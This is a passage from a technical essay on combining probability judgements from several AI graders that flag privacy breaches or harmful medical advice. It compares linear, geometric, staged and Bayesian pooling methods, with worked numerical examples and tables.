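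sum over A and i of w_i(A) (P(A) − p_i(A))².

If the weights on each claim sum to 1, the answer is the same as before, because the formula then equals the squared distance from the category-weighted figures plus a constant. But the weights need not sum to 1. An evaluator can weight each grader by the inverse of its error variance, so that the fit moves a claim less when the panel judges it precisely. If the total weight on N were four times that on V or M, N would absorb only a ninth of the excess.

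Hess and Levine give such weights a statistical meaning. Suppose each grader has seen some number of independent trials of a claim and reports the share in which it was true. The most likely coherent probabilities then minimise a weighted sum of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where q is the reported probability, p is the fitted one and the weight is the number of trials. A specialist's weight therefore measures how much experience its figure represents. With equal total weights on the three claims, this measure moves probabilities near 0 or 1 less than those near the middle.

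| Correction | V | M | N | Any violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Rescaling | 0.424 | 0.348 | 0.227 | 0.773 |
| Least squares on V, M and N | 0.453 | 0.353 | 0.193 | 0.807 |
| Least squares, with four times the weight on N | 0.418 | 0.318 | 0.264 | 0.736 |
| Maximum likelihood, with equal total weights | 0.437 | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0.784 |
| Least squares, with "any violation" added to the list | 0.432 | 0.332 | 0.236 | 0.764 |
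| Least squares, with "no fault" split into two equal categories | 0.480 | 0.380 | 0.140 | 0.860 |

#### The answer depends on the list of claims

The last two rows of the table show the main weakness of this method. Including "any violation" at 0.7 in the fit adds no information, because both graders had already assigned 0.3 to "no fault". But the fit now penalises a departure from that judgement twice, so V falls from 0.453 to 0.432.

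Hess and Levine's remedy is to make the fit depend on what each expert's statements imply, regardless of which claims the expert states. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of clouds implies a 30% chance of a clear sky, so stating the second figure should not change the result. Their method lists every claim whose probability follows from an expert's statements, or a smaller standard set of these claims, and divides by the length of the list so that experts who say more don't gain influence. In the running example, the full list contains V, M, N and their negations. Each negation has the same error as its claim, so the least-squares answer returns to 0.453, 0.353 and 0.193.

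This does not help when the evaluator splits a category. If the evaluator splits "no fault" into "helpful" and "unhelpful", each at 0.15, least squares on the four outcomes spreads the excess over four probabilities instead of three. The probability of a violation rises to 0.86, although no judgement about violations has changed.

The method also keeps less expertise than one would expect from the weights. Least squares subtracts the same amount from V and M, so V stays 0.10 above M, as in the equal-weight pool. The specialist weights only raise the probability of a violation. If the evaluator also fixes "any violation" at the agreed 0.7, the fit gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the same as the equal-weight pool.

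Whenever two graders agree on "any violation" and the fit must preserve that agreement, least squares gives each grader the average of its weights on V and M. A grader with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5 for both categories, and one with 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.6. The evaluator could have chosen those common weights at the start.

### Correcting each grader before pooling

Coherent approximation is more useful for single graders, which can contradict themselves before any pooling. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured two kinds of contradiction in graders' judgements of answers to 580 questions from two public benchmarks. In the first, a grader's scores conflict with its direct comparisons, for instance when it prefers the answer it scored lower. In the second, its comparisons form a cycle, or it judges x equal to y and y equal to z, but not x equal to z.

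Wang and colleagues found that, with Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.32% of pairs, and comparisons were inconsistent in 15.22% of the small groups of answers they checked. They had the grader score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each. For comparisons, they presented each pair in both orders and added up the probabilities of each result. Conflicts between scores and comparisons fell to 14.89%, inconsistent comparisons fell to 4.40%, and agreement with human-verified comparisons improved.

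The measuring method causes some of these contradictions. On a 5-point scale, two answers often get the same score, and Wang and colleagues count it as a conflict if the grader then prefers one of them. Their baseline also records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the answers, which creates inconsistent ties. The graders they tested, such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models, are no longer current, so newer ones may contradict themselves less. Still, with a remaining conflict rate of almost 15%, evaluators should probably check each grader's answers for incoherence.

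When weights vary by category, the result depends on whether the evaluator corrects each grader's answers before pooling them. Suppose grader 1 answers three separate prompts with 0.7 for V, 0.2 for M and 0.4 for N. Least squares corrects these to the 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 of the running example. If the evaluator makes this correction first, pools with the specialist weights and then corrects again, V gets 0.453. If the evaluator pools the raw answers and corrects only at the end, V gets 0.493, because most of grader 1's inflated figure for privacy enters the pool uncorrected. With common weights, the two procedures agree as long as no figure reaches 0.

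The size of the correction is also informative. Hess and Levine suggest that when several estimates of a language model's beliefs about related claims are far from coherent, the model may have no settled belief about them. Their proposal concerns estimates from a model's internal states, but an evaluator could apply the same idea to a grader's answers. If a grader's answers about an output need a large correction, the evaluator could give that grader less weight on every claim about that output.

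### Asking specialists only about their own claims

An evaluator who asks each grader only about the claims it judges well, and then averages the available answers, is still weighting graders by category, because every grader that was not asked gets a weight of 0.

Pettigrew illustrates the problem with three claims, exactly one of which is true. The first person assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The second assigns 0.2 and 0.6 to the first two and nothing to the third, although coherence requires 0.2. Averaging the available figures gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1.15 instead of 1.

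| Method | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available figures, then rescale | 0.130 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Least squares on the available figures | 0.113 | 0.463 | 0.425 |
| Fill in the implied 0.2, then average | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.350 |

In the first two rows, the second person loses influence on the third claim by leaving an implied figure unstated. Pettigrew argues that stating it should make no difference, a principle he calls extension invariance. He proves that coherent approximation violates this principle for every differentiable measure of distance. Doubling the weight on the only stated figure for the third claim doesn't solve the problem either, since it gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

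Filling in implied figures can also improve accuracy. Suppose each of two people is equally likely to state or omit the implied figures, and that omission is unrelated to the probabilities. Averaging the completed judgements then has a lower expected squared error than least squares on the stated ones. The assumption about omission could fail for AI graders, because a grader that mentions only the faults it rates as likely omits the claims to which it gives low probabilities.

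#### Filling gaps that coherence leaves open

If a grader's answers don't determine the missing figures, Pettigrew fills them with as little extra opinion as possible. Among the probability functions that fit the grader's answers and evidence, he chooses the one with the highest entropy,

H(P) = − sum over outcomes ω of P(ω) log P(ω),

which is the one that spreads the undecided probability most evenly. The evaluator then pools the completed judgements with an ordinary rule, such as a linear pool with common weights.

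Suppose the privacy grader gives V a probability of 0.8, the medical grader gives M a probability of 0.8, and neither answers anything else. Their completed judgements for V, M and "no fault" are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the equal-weight average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Pettigrew compares this with a method that chooses the probabilities closest to everything the two graders could consistently believe. That method gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rules out "no fault" although neither grader did. Choosing the average with the highest entropy gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), but this requires assuming that each grader considers the other's fault impossible. Pettigrew's own result avoids both problems and gives "no fault" a probability between those two values.

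In the running example, the specialists would report only 0.6 for V and 0.5 for M. The completed judgements are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and the pool gives 0.425, 0.350 and 0.225. "Any violation" gets 0.775 rather than the probability the graders agree on, because the evaluator never asked them for it. The method preserves expertise only by discarding the judgements of non-specialists. If each grader reported on all three outcomes, there would be no gaps to fill and the result would be the ordinary equal-weight pool.

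An even spread is a poor guess when some outcomes are much more common than others. Suppose 90% of outputs have no fault and 5% have each of the two kinds of fault. If the evaluator divides each grader's undecided probability in those proportions, the pool gives 0.313 and 0.261 for the two faults and 0.426 for no fault, so "any violation" falls from 0.775 to 0.574. Pettigrew's method can use such evidence, but only if the evaluator supplies it. He also defends the method mainly for groups that speak as one body, such as scientists who write a paper together, where nobody should attribute opinions to members that they did not express. A developer who wants the most accurate verdict has less reason to be this cautious.

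### Pooling in stages

Another approach splits the judgement into a sequence of questions and weights the graders differently for each. The panel might first estimate the probability that there is any violation and then, assuming there is one, the probabilities that it is a privacy breach or harmful medical advice. Multiplying the estimates always gives coherent probabilities, because each stage divides up the probability assigned by the previous one.

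Suppose grader 1 is better at recognising violations and grader 2 is better at identifying their type, with weights of 0.9 for the better grader at each stage. Both graders put the probability of a violation at 0.7. If there is one, their probabilities of a privacy breach are 0.857 and 0.286. The pooled figure for the type is

0.1 × 0.857 + 0.9 × 0.286 = 0.343,

so V gets 0.7 × 0.343 = 0.24 and M gets 0.46. The shared judgement about "any violation" survives, and grader 2's expertise has a clear effect on the type.

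This works less well when each grader specialises in one fault. The evaluator then has to decide which fault to consider first. If privacy comes first, grader 1's weight of 0.9 applies to V directly, and grader 2's weight of 0.9 applies only to whether an answer without a privacy breach contains harmful advice.

| Order of the stages | V | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy first, then medicine | 0.560 | 0.259 | 0.182 |
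| Medicine first, then privacy | 0.346 | 0.460 | 0.194 |

In either order, the fault that comes first keeps its category-weighted probability, and the other fault's probability has to fit within the remainder. A developer who alerts the privacy team when the probability of a privacy fault exceeds 0.5 would do so under only one of the two orders. Pennock and Wellman's theorem on chains of questions rules out a general way to avoid this dependence on order. The evaluator therefore needs a reason for the chosen order, such as a real difference between recognising a violation and classifying it.

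#### Overruling a unanimous judgement

Staged pooling preserves unanimity about the first question but not about the final claims. Suppose grader 1 gives a violation a probability of 0.8 and considers both types equally likely. Grader 2 puts the probability of a violation at 0.5 and thinks that 80% of violations would be privacy breaches. Both graders then give V, the claim that there is a privacy breach, a probability of 0.4, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.8.

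If the panel takes the first answer from grader 1 and the second from grader 2, V gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If their specialities are reversed, V gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The graders' agreement on 0.4 is therefore spurious unanimity. Someone who trusts the division of expertise should accept 0.64, but the evaluator would need evidence that each grader is better at its own stage.

The result of staged pooling can also depend heavily on whether the graders update on new information before or after pooling. The order doesn't matter if they learn that there is a violation, because only the first stage changes. But suppose they learn that the answer contains no harmful medical advice, and that grader 1 has a weight of 0.9 on recognising violations and grader 2 has a weight of 0.9 on their type. Pooling first and then updating gives V a probability of 0.24/0.54 = 0.44. If the graders update first, any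 violation must be a privacy breach, so grader 1's weight of 0.9 applies to V and the result is 0.64. Under the equal-weight linear pool, the two orders differ by only 0.04 in the same situation.

### Premise-based pooling

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop a related method in which the panel pools basic claims, which they call premises, and derives the rest. They require event-wise independence only for the premises, which answers their own objection about compound claims such as "snow or wind".

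Suppose an answer can have both faults, so that V and M are separate yes/no questions. The panel can take 0.56 and 0.46 as its probabilities for the premises and derive the probability of at least one fault. To do so, it needs an estimate of how strongly the faults are correlated. For a correlation ρ, the probability of both is

P(V)P(M) + ρ √(P(V)(1 − P(V)) P(M)(1 − P(M))).

With ρ = 0, the probability of at least one fault is 0.76, as before, and with ρ = 0.2 it is 0.71. The correlation could be an average of the graders' correlations, as Dietrich and List suggest, but the evaluator has to check that it is compatible with the pooled premises. The highest possible correlation here is about 0.82. A correlation of 0.9 would make the probability of both faults occurring together 0.48, which exceeds the 0.46 for M alone.

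#### What the theorems allow

Dietrich and List's theorems apply the agenda conditions from their companion paper to the premises alone. If the panel must preserve unanimous certainty about every claim, including derived ones, it can't use different specialists even for two unconnected questions.

Requiring the panel to preserve unanimous certainty only about the premises themselves is a much weaker restriction. It forces a single pooling function for all premises only when the premises are path-connected. For any other finite set of premises, some rule meets the requirements while treating premises differently. The evaluator can then keep a specialist for each unconnected premise, but unanimous certainty about what follows from the premises may not be preserved.

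But even when premises can be treated differently, their weights can't always be chosen freely. Suppose V and M exclude each other, as in the running example, and are the only premises. They are not path-connected, so they can be treated differently. Yet if each specialist has a weight of 0.9 on its own fault and is certain of that fault, V and M both get 0.9, which is incoherent because their probabilities can't total more than 1. A coherent alternative would give V the lowest figure from any grader and M the average, but this favours caution about privacy, not expertise in it. If "no fault" is also a premise, common weights are again the only option.

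The pooled result therefore depends heavily on the choice of premises, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test identifies the basic claims. Separate faults with separate causes are natural premises, but when the categories are mutually exclusive labels for a main fault, none of them is more basic than the others.

### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling multiplies the graders' probabilities instead of adding them. The pooled probability of each outcome ω is

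P(ω) = c × p_1(ω)^(w_1) × ... × p_n(ω)^(w_n),

where the weights sum to 1 and c makes the results sum to 1. The probability of any other claim is the sum over the outcomes it covers. With equal weights, the running example gives 0.398 for V, 0.257 for M and 0.345 for N.

Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* connects this rule with coherent approximation. Each scoring rule defines a divergence between forecasts, and the corresponding pooling method picks the forecast with the smallest weighted average divergence from the experts' forecasts. The squared-error rule leads to linear pooling and the logarithmic rule to geometric pooling, so both are nearest-judgement methods with one weight per grader.

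#### Why updating works

The main advantage of geometric pooling is that the result is the same whether graders update before or after pooling. Dietrich and List give a short proof in their 2014 chapter. Let L(ω) be the probability of the new evidence if ω is true. Updating multiplies each grader's p_i(ω) by L(ω) and rescales. Pooling these updated probabilities geometrically raises L(ω) to the power w_1 + ... + w_n, which leaves it unchanged because the weights sum to 1. Updating the pool directly also multiplies it by L(ω), so the two results are equal after rescaling.

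For example, if the panel learns that the answer contains no harmful medical advice, the equal-weight geometric pool gives V a probability of 0.536 in either order, whereas the linear pool gave 0.533 or 0.571 depending on the order.

Dietrich and List consider this property compelling when people have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. AI graders usually fit that description because they read the same output. If the graders consult different documents, a statistical model of their evidence is more appropriate.

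The proof relies on common weights. If an evaluator replaces w_i with a weight w_i(ω) for each outcome, the specialist weights give 0.426, 0.337 and 0.237. These pooled probabilities are still coherent, and they still match the graders' own when the graders agree on everything. But when grader i updates, it divides all its probabilities by a number Z_i, so the pool contains Z_i raised to the power −w_i(ω). Rescaling removes this factor when the weights are common, because it is the same for every outcome, but category weights make it vary between outcomes and distort the result. After the panel rules out M, V's pooled probability is 0.642 if the graders pool first and 0.586 if they update first. Geometric pooling with category weights therefore loses its main advantage, unless the graders agree on how likely the new evidence was.

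#### Merging outcomes changes the result

Both graders in the example give "any violation" a probability of 0.7, but the equal-weight geometric pool gives it 0.655. If the evaluator merges V and M before pooling, so that each grader reports 0.7 and 0.3, the pool gives 0.7.

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses an example of this problem by Alex Mennen, with three experts and three outcomes. In a version with the same structure, three graders assign V, M and N odds of 4:1:1, 1:4:1 and 1:1:4. Multiplying these gives 4:4:4, so the pooled probability of V is 1/3. If the evaluator cares only about privacy and merges M and N before pooling, the odds of V are 4:2, 1:5 and 1:5. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.43, so the pooled probability of V is 0.30.

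*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* attributes the difference to information lost when someone summarises evidence about three outcomes as evidence about two. The strength of evidence against "not V" depends on how likely M and N were relative to each other. Mennen replies in the comments that the discrepancy comes from the experts' different beliefs about what happens if V is false, which only the three-outcome calculation uses.

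The running example supports Mennen's explanation. A geometric average of unequal numbers is lower than their arithmetic average. The graders agree on the probability of "any violation" but disagree about which kind it would be, so the pooled figures for V and M both shrink, while the figure for N does not. Rescaling then moves probability from the violations to "no fault". If the graders agreed on how to divide the probability of a violation between V and M, merging the two would make no difference.

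This property is awkward for a safety check. Suppose two graders are each 99% sure that there is a violation, but one gives V 0.98 and the other gives M 0.98. The geometric pool raises the probability of "no fault" from 0.01 to about 0.05. Dividing violations into finer categories gives graders more ways to disagree and can further lower the pooled probability of a violation.

Extreme probabilities also have a large influence on the geometric pool. In an example by Neyman and Roughgarden, two weather models give a hurricane probabilities of 0.1% and 20%. The linear pool gives about 10% and the geometric pool 1.6%. Neyman and Roughgarden consider the lower result desirable when the very low forecast reflects good evidence. But a grader may also report a very low probability because it failed to notice a breach. If a privacy specialist gives a breach 0.6 and a careless grader gives it 0.001,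 the equal-weight geometric pool for a yes/no question is 0.037, while the linear pool is 0.30. A grader that gives an outcome a probability of exactly 0 vetoes it, and the formula is undefined if every outcome gets a 0 from some grader. Geometric pooling therefore satisfies universal domain only if the evaluator excludes zeros, for instance by setting a minimum probability.

### How the methods compare

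The table uses the specialist weights where a method allows them and equal weights otherwise. The staged result assumes that grader 1 is better at recognising violations and grader 2 at identifying their type.

| Method | V, M and N in the running example | Coherent | Preserves unanimous judgements | Event-wise independent | Same result if graders update before or after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
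| Category-weighted pool, uncorrected | 0.56, 0.46, 0.30 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear pool with common weights | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rescaling | 0.424, 0.348, 0.227 | Yes | Only if graders agree on everything | No | No |
| Nearest coherent judgement, by least squares | 0.453, 0.353, 0.193 | Yes | Only if graders agree on everything | No | No |
| Filling gaps, then linear pooling | 0.425, 0.350, 0.225 | Yes | On claims that every grader judges | No | No |
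| Staged pooling, violation before type | 0.24, 0.46, 0.30 | Yes | On the first question, or if graders agree on everything | Only for the first question | Only if they learn the answer to the first question |
| Premise-based pooling | 0.56 and 0.46, if both faults can occur together | Yes, if the pooled premises are compatible | On premises | Only for premises | No |
| Geometric pool with common weights | 0.398, 0.257, 0.345 | Yes | Only if graders agree on everything | No | Yes |
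| Geometric pool with category weights | 0.426, 0.337, 0.237 | Yes | Only if graders agree on everything | No | No |

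## Treating the graders' outputs as evidence in one statistical model

An evaluator can treat the graders' judgements as evidence, as a doctor treats test results, instead of averaging them. The evaluator starts with a prior probability that an output has a fault, estimates how often each grader reports the fault when it is present and when it is absent, and applies Bayes' theorem to the reports. The earlier calculation that compared two experts with a unanimous panel used a small model of this kind. Each grader's error rates can differ between categories to reflect its expertise.

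### Error rates for each category

Let α_i be the share of true faults that grader i flags, and let β_i be the share of clean outputs that it leaves unflagged. If the graders' errors are independent given whether the output has a fault, a flag from grader i multiplies the odds of a fault by α_i/(1 − β_i), and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − α_i)/β_i.

Suppose that 20% of outputs contain harmful medical advice and 20% breach privacy. In medicine, grader 1 flags 90% of true faults and 10% of clean outputs, while grader 2 flags 70% and 30%. In privacy, the two graders' rates are swapped. Grader 1 is therefore the medical specialist here, unlike in the running example. If grader 1 flags an output for medical advice and grader 2 does not, the odds of a fault are

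0.25 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96,

which is a probability of 0.49. If the same thing happens in privacy, the odds are 0.25 × (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.065, a probability of 0.06.

| Who flags the output | Probability of harmful medical advice | Probability of a privacy breach |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grader 1 only | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Grader 2 only | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Neither grader | 0.01 | 0.01 |

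Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a weighted vote. When a grader's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, the weights match the log-odds weights described earlier. The model also covers graders whose two error rates differ, which matters for rare faults. Suppose that 3% of outputs breach privacy, and that a grader flags half of the breaches and 1% of the clean outputs. A flag raises the probability of a breach from 3% to 61%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 1.5%.

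### Why all categories need one joint model

An evaluator who builds a separate model for each category can still get contradictory results, even if every error rate is correct. Suppose each answer has at most one main fault, with prior probabilities of 0.2 for V, 0.2 for M and 0.6 for N, and each grader names one of the three. The table gives grader 1's probabilities of naming each category, and grader 2's are the same with V and M exchanged.

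| True category | Grader 1 names V | Grader 1 names M | Grader 1 names N |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| N | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

These figures are consistent with the earlier error rates. Grader 1 names M for 90% of answers with harmful medical advice and for 10% of the others. It names V for 70% of answers with a privacy breach and for 30% of the others.

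Now suppose that grader 1 names M and grader 2 names V. Given that only grader 1 flagged M, a separate model for M gives it a probability of 0.49, and the model for V also gives 0.49. Each grader names some violation in 88% of answers that have one and in 48% of answers that don't, so a model for "any violation" gives 0.69 when both graders report one. But the probabilities of M and V sum to 0.98.

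The joint model multiplies each category's prior by the probability of both reports:

- V: 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.018
- M: 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.018
- N: 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.006

Dividing by the total of 0.042 gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, so "any violation" has a probability of 0.86.

The separate models give inconsistent probabilities because each uses a different part of the evidence. The model for M uses the fact that grader 2 did not name M, but ignores that it named V instead. The model for "any violation" uses the two reports of a fault, but ignores that each came from the specialist in that fault. To be coherent, the evaluator must base every category's probability on the same evidence and the same model.

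The joint model therefore violates event-wise independence. If grader 2 had named N instead of V, the probability of M would have been 0.53 instead of 0.43, although grader 2 rejects M in both cases. But the evaluator can add new evidence in any order. If a doctor rules out harmful medical advice, the probability of V becomes 0.018/0.024 = 0.75, whether the evaluator learns this before or after the graders' reports.

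### Estimating error rates without human labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate error rates from the graders' reports alone. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe it as a special case of a more general algorithm. For a yes/no fault, it works as follows:

1. Give each output t a provisional probability γ_t of having the fault, such as the share of graders that flag it.
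2. Use these probabilities as partial labels. The new prior is the average of γ_t. The new α_i is the sum of γ_t over the outputs that grader i flags, divided by the sum over all outputs. The new β_i is the sum of 1 − γ_t over the outputs that grader i does not flag, divided by the sum over all outputs.
3. Apply Bayes' theorem with the new prior and error rates to get a new γ_t for each output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

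For example, suppose three outputs have provisional probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a grader flags the first two. The grader's estimated α is (0.9 + 0.6)/1.6 = 0.94, and its estimated β is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64. If some outputs have human labels, the evaluator can fix their γ_t at 1 or 0 throughout.

The method works because accurate graders agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose that a grader's misses and false alarms are equally common, so that one accuracy a_i describes it. If errors are independent given the truth, graders i and j agree with probability (1 + c_ij)/2, where

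c_ij = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

With three graders, the evaluator can solve for each accuracy, since (2a_1 − 1)² = c_12 c_13 / c_23. If the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%. The evaluator can recover the accuracies from these rates. Taking the square root gives two solutions, one in which the graders are mostly right and one in which they are mostly wrong, so the evaluator has to assume the first.

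The assumption of independent errors is essential. Suppose that graders 2 and 3 share some of their mistakes and therefore agree on 80% of outputs instead of 62%. The same equations then give accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82. The method counts shared errors as evidence of skill and ranks the best grader last. This is a serious risk with AI graders, and a method of this kind had mixed results in the nine-grader study.

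When graders' errors are independent, the method can help a lot. Balasubramanian and colleagues simulated six such graders on 200 outputs. When the graders varied widely in quality and some were worse than chance, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 59.7% under a simple majority vote to 72.6%. With six strong graders, accuracy rose only from 99.5% to 99.7%.

### Modelling errors that graders share

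To allow for shared errors, Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let J_i be 1 if grader i flags the output and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the output has the fault and 0 if not. The probability of a pattern of votes, given Y, is proportional to

exp( sum over i of h_i(Y) J_i + sum over pairs i < k of W_ik(Y) J_i J_k ).

The number h_i(Y) sets how readily grader i flags outputs of that kind. W_ik(Y) is positive if graders i and k tend to flag the same outputs and negative if they tend not to. The three models in the paper differ in what they assume about W.

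| Assumption about pairs of graders | Most accurate rule | Numbers to estimate for six graders |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction (W is zero) | Weighted vote | 13 |
| The same interactions for faulty and clean outputs | Weighted vote with adjusted weights | 28 |
| Different interactions for faulty and clean outputs | Weighted vote plus a term for each pair that flags together | 43 |

In the second model, the pair terms cancel when we divide the probability of the votes given a fault by their probability given no fault, so the evaluator can still use a weighted vote but must account for the interactions when choosing the weights. In the third model, a pair's agreement is evidence about the output, so a weighted vote is generally not enough.

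Assuming independence can produce badly wrong probabilities. In one numerical example, two of three graders tend to flag together, and the third rarely joins them. When the third grader and only one of the pair flag an output, the correct model puts the probability of a fault at 0.04, but a model that assumes independence puts it at 0.97, even with each grader's true error rates. The example is extreme, because two of the graders are worse than chance and this pattern appears in only about 0.25% of outputs. Across all patterns, assuming independence lowers accuracy only from about 86% to 84%.

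#### What larger panels cannot fix

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding graders does not always solve the problem. In their first theorem, each grader flags half of the faulty outputs and half of the clean ones, so no single vote is informative. But the graders mostly vote the same way on a faulty output, whether or not they flag it, and split about evenly on a clean one. As the panel grows, a rule based on how one-sided the vote is becomes almost perfect, while a rule that assumes the graders are independent can do no better than always guessing the more common class.

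The second theorem covers graders that are each better than chance. On faulty outputs, a large panel usually votes overwhelmingly "yes" but occasionally votes overwhelmingly "no". On clean outputs, it votes "no" by a smaller majority. In one of the paper's simulated settings, the theorem's formulas imply that about 98% of graders give the same answer on a faulty output, that this answer is wrong about 5% of the time, and that about 84% vote "no" on a clean output. However many graders there are, the rule that assumes independence misses the faulty outputs on which the panel votes "no", just under 4% of all outputs. The correct rule instead treats a 98% "no" vote as a sign of a fault.

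A third theorem shows that a similar gap can remain when a hidden feature of each output, such as its difficulty, affects all the graders. These results concern very large panels and known interactions. A panel of six could not reliably distinguish an 84% majority from a 98% one, so the theorems give little indication of how much a typical panel would gain.

#### Results with real graders

The experiments give a better idea of the likely gain. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, make yes/no judgements about whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is good. The researchers fitted each statistical model without human labels, on 2,500, 3,000 and 1,000 outputs respectively, and used the labels to test the results. The table gives average accuracy over 20 trials.

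| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same interactions | Ising, different interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The most flexible model beat the weighted vote by seven or eight percentage points on every task, a much larger gain than the nine-grader study got from weights that allowed for correlation. However, the researchers tuned the models' settings by hand for the best performance, which may favour the models with more settings. They also did not report the accuracy of the best single grader, which was the hardest baseline to beat in several other studies. Each task involved one kind of judgement, so the results do not show what separate error rates for connected categories would add.

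### When averaging agrees with the model

Graders that return probabilities fit into the same framework. The evaluator treats a report of 0.8 as an observation and asks how often the grader gives that figure for faulty and for clean outputs. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, studied when simple pooling formulas agree with such a model. They define an expert as someone who shares the evaluator's starting beliefs but has more information, so an evaluator who heard only that expert's probability would adopt it.

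AI graders rarely meet this standard without correction. If a grader gives some outputs a 0.8 probability of breaching privacy, but only 55% of them do, the evaluator can replace 0.8 with 0.55. Making this correction separately for each category is another way to use a grader's expertise in particular categories.

Even after this correction, averaging conflicts with the model. Let p_1 and p_2 be two experts' probabilities for a claim, and suppose the evaluator adopts the weighted average w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2, where both weights are positive and sum to 1. Across the cases in which expert 1 reports x, the claim is true with probability x, so the pooled probability must also average x. Expert 2's reports in those cases must therefore average x too. The same argument applies with the experts exchanged, so the average of p_1 p_2 equals both the average of p_1² and the average of p_2². The average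 of (p_1 − p_2)² is then zero, so the experts never disagree.

Including the prior in the average helps only if its weight is negative. For two equally informative experts whose reports have correlation ρ, a linear formula can be coherent only if each expert has a weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the prior has a weight of −(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). If ρ is 0.6, the weights are 0.625 for each expert and −0.25 for the prior. When the prior is 0.2 and both experts report 0.4, the pooled probability is 0.45, which is further from the prior than either report because each expert has some information that the other lacks.

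*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a similar result for forecasts of continuous quantities, in which an average of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. An average can still be a useful approximation. In *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, DeGroot and Mortera derived the best linear weights for people who share a prior and have seen related data.

Dawid and colleagues found linear, harmonic and logarithmic pools that are coherent under particular assumptions about the joint distribution of the experts' reports. But the reports alone don't determine the right formula. If the reports are on a continuous scale and some formula is coherent with their joint distribution, then a formula that always returns 0 or 1 is also coherent with it. An evaluator therefore needs human labels, or an assumption such as independent errors, to know how confident the pooled judgement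 should be.

#### Pooling weights as beliefs about reliability

Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, starts from a weighted average instead and asks what someone who uses it must believe. Suppose Raquel gives a claim probability r, learns that Quassim gives it q, and moves to wq + (1 − w)r. This is a valid Bayesian update if she has suitable beliefs about his reports, including that they will equal r on average.

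If she also expects him to report a figure close to 0 or 1, the weight w equals the probability that he supports the claim when it is true minus the probability that he supports it when it is false, which is α + β − 1 in the earlier notation. Grader 1 would have a weight of 0.8 in medicine and 0.4 in privacy. An evaluator could set such weights by estimating how often each grader misses the fault in each category and how often it raises a false alarm.

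The match is exact only if the grader flags as many outputs as the evaluator expects to be faulty. Grader 1 flags 26% of outputs in medicine, although only 20% are faulty. Under Bayes' theorem, its flag raises the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.69, but a weight of 0.8 would raise it to 0.84. With several graders, the weights also depend on the order in which the evaluator considers their reports. Because Romeijn's model covers one claim at a time, weights set this way can still be inconsistent across connected categories.

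#### Deferring to several experts

Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that no pooling formula suits every pair of experts, because the right answer depends on how their evidence is related. In his examples, an urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, and one of the 50 has an invisible mark. An expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others, and reports the share of white marbles in the jar as the probability that the marked one is white.

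If each expert's nine other marbles come from a separate random draw, and the prior is r, reports of y and z lead to a probability of

yz(1 − r) / (yz(1 − r) + (1 − y)(1 − z)r).

With a prior of 0.5, two reports of 0.8 give 0.94. This rightly breaks the unanimity principle, because each report is additional evidence that the marble is white. If both graders gave "any violation" a probability of 0.7 on independent evidence and the prior was 0.2, the evaluator should raise that probability to 0.96. If the prior was 0.9, the evaluator should lower it to 0.38.

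If the jars share some marbles, the answer lies between this figure and the one for identical evidence. Weatherson approximates it by averaging the formula above with the geometric pool, weighting the formula by the share of the evidence that is independent. If half the evidence is independent, two reports of 0.8 give about 0.87.

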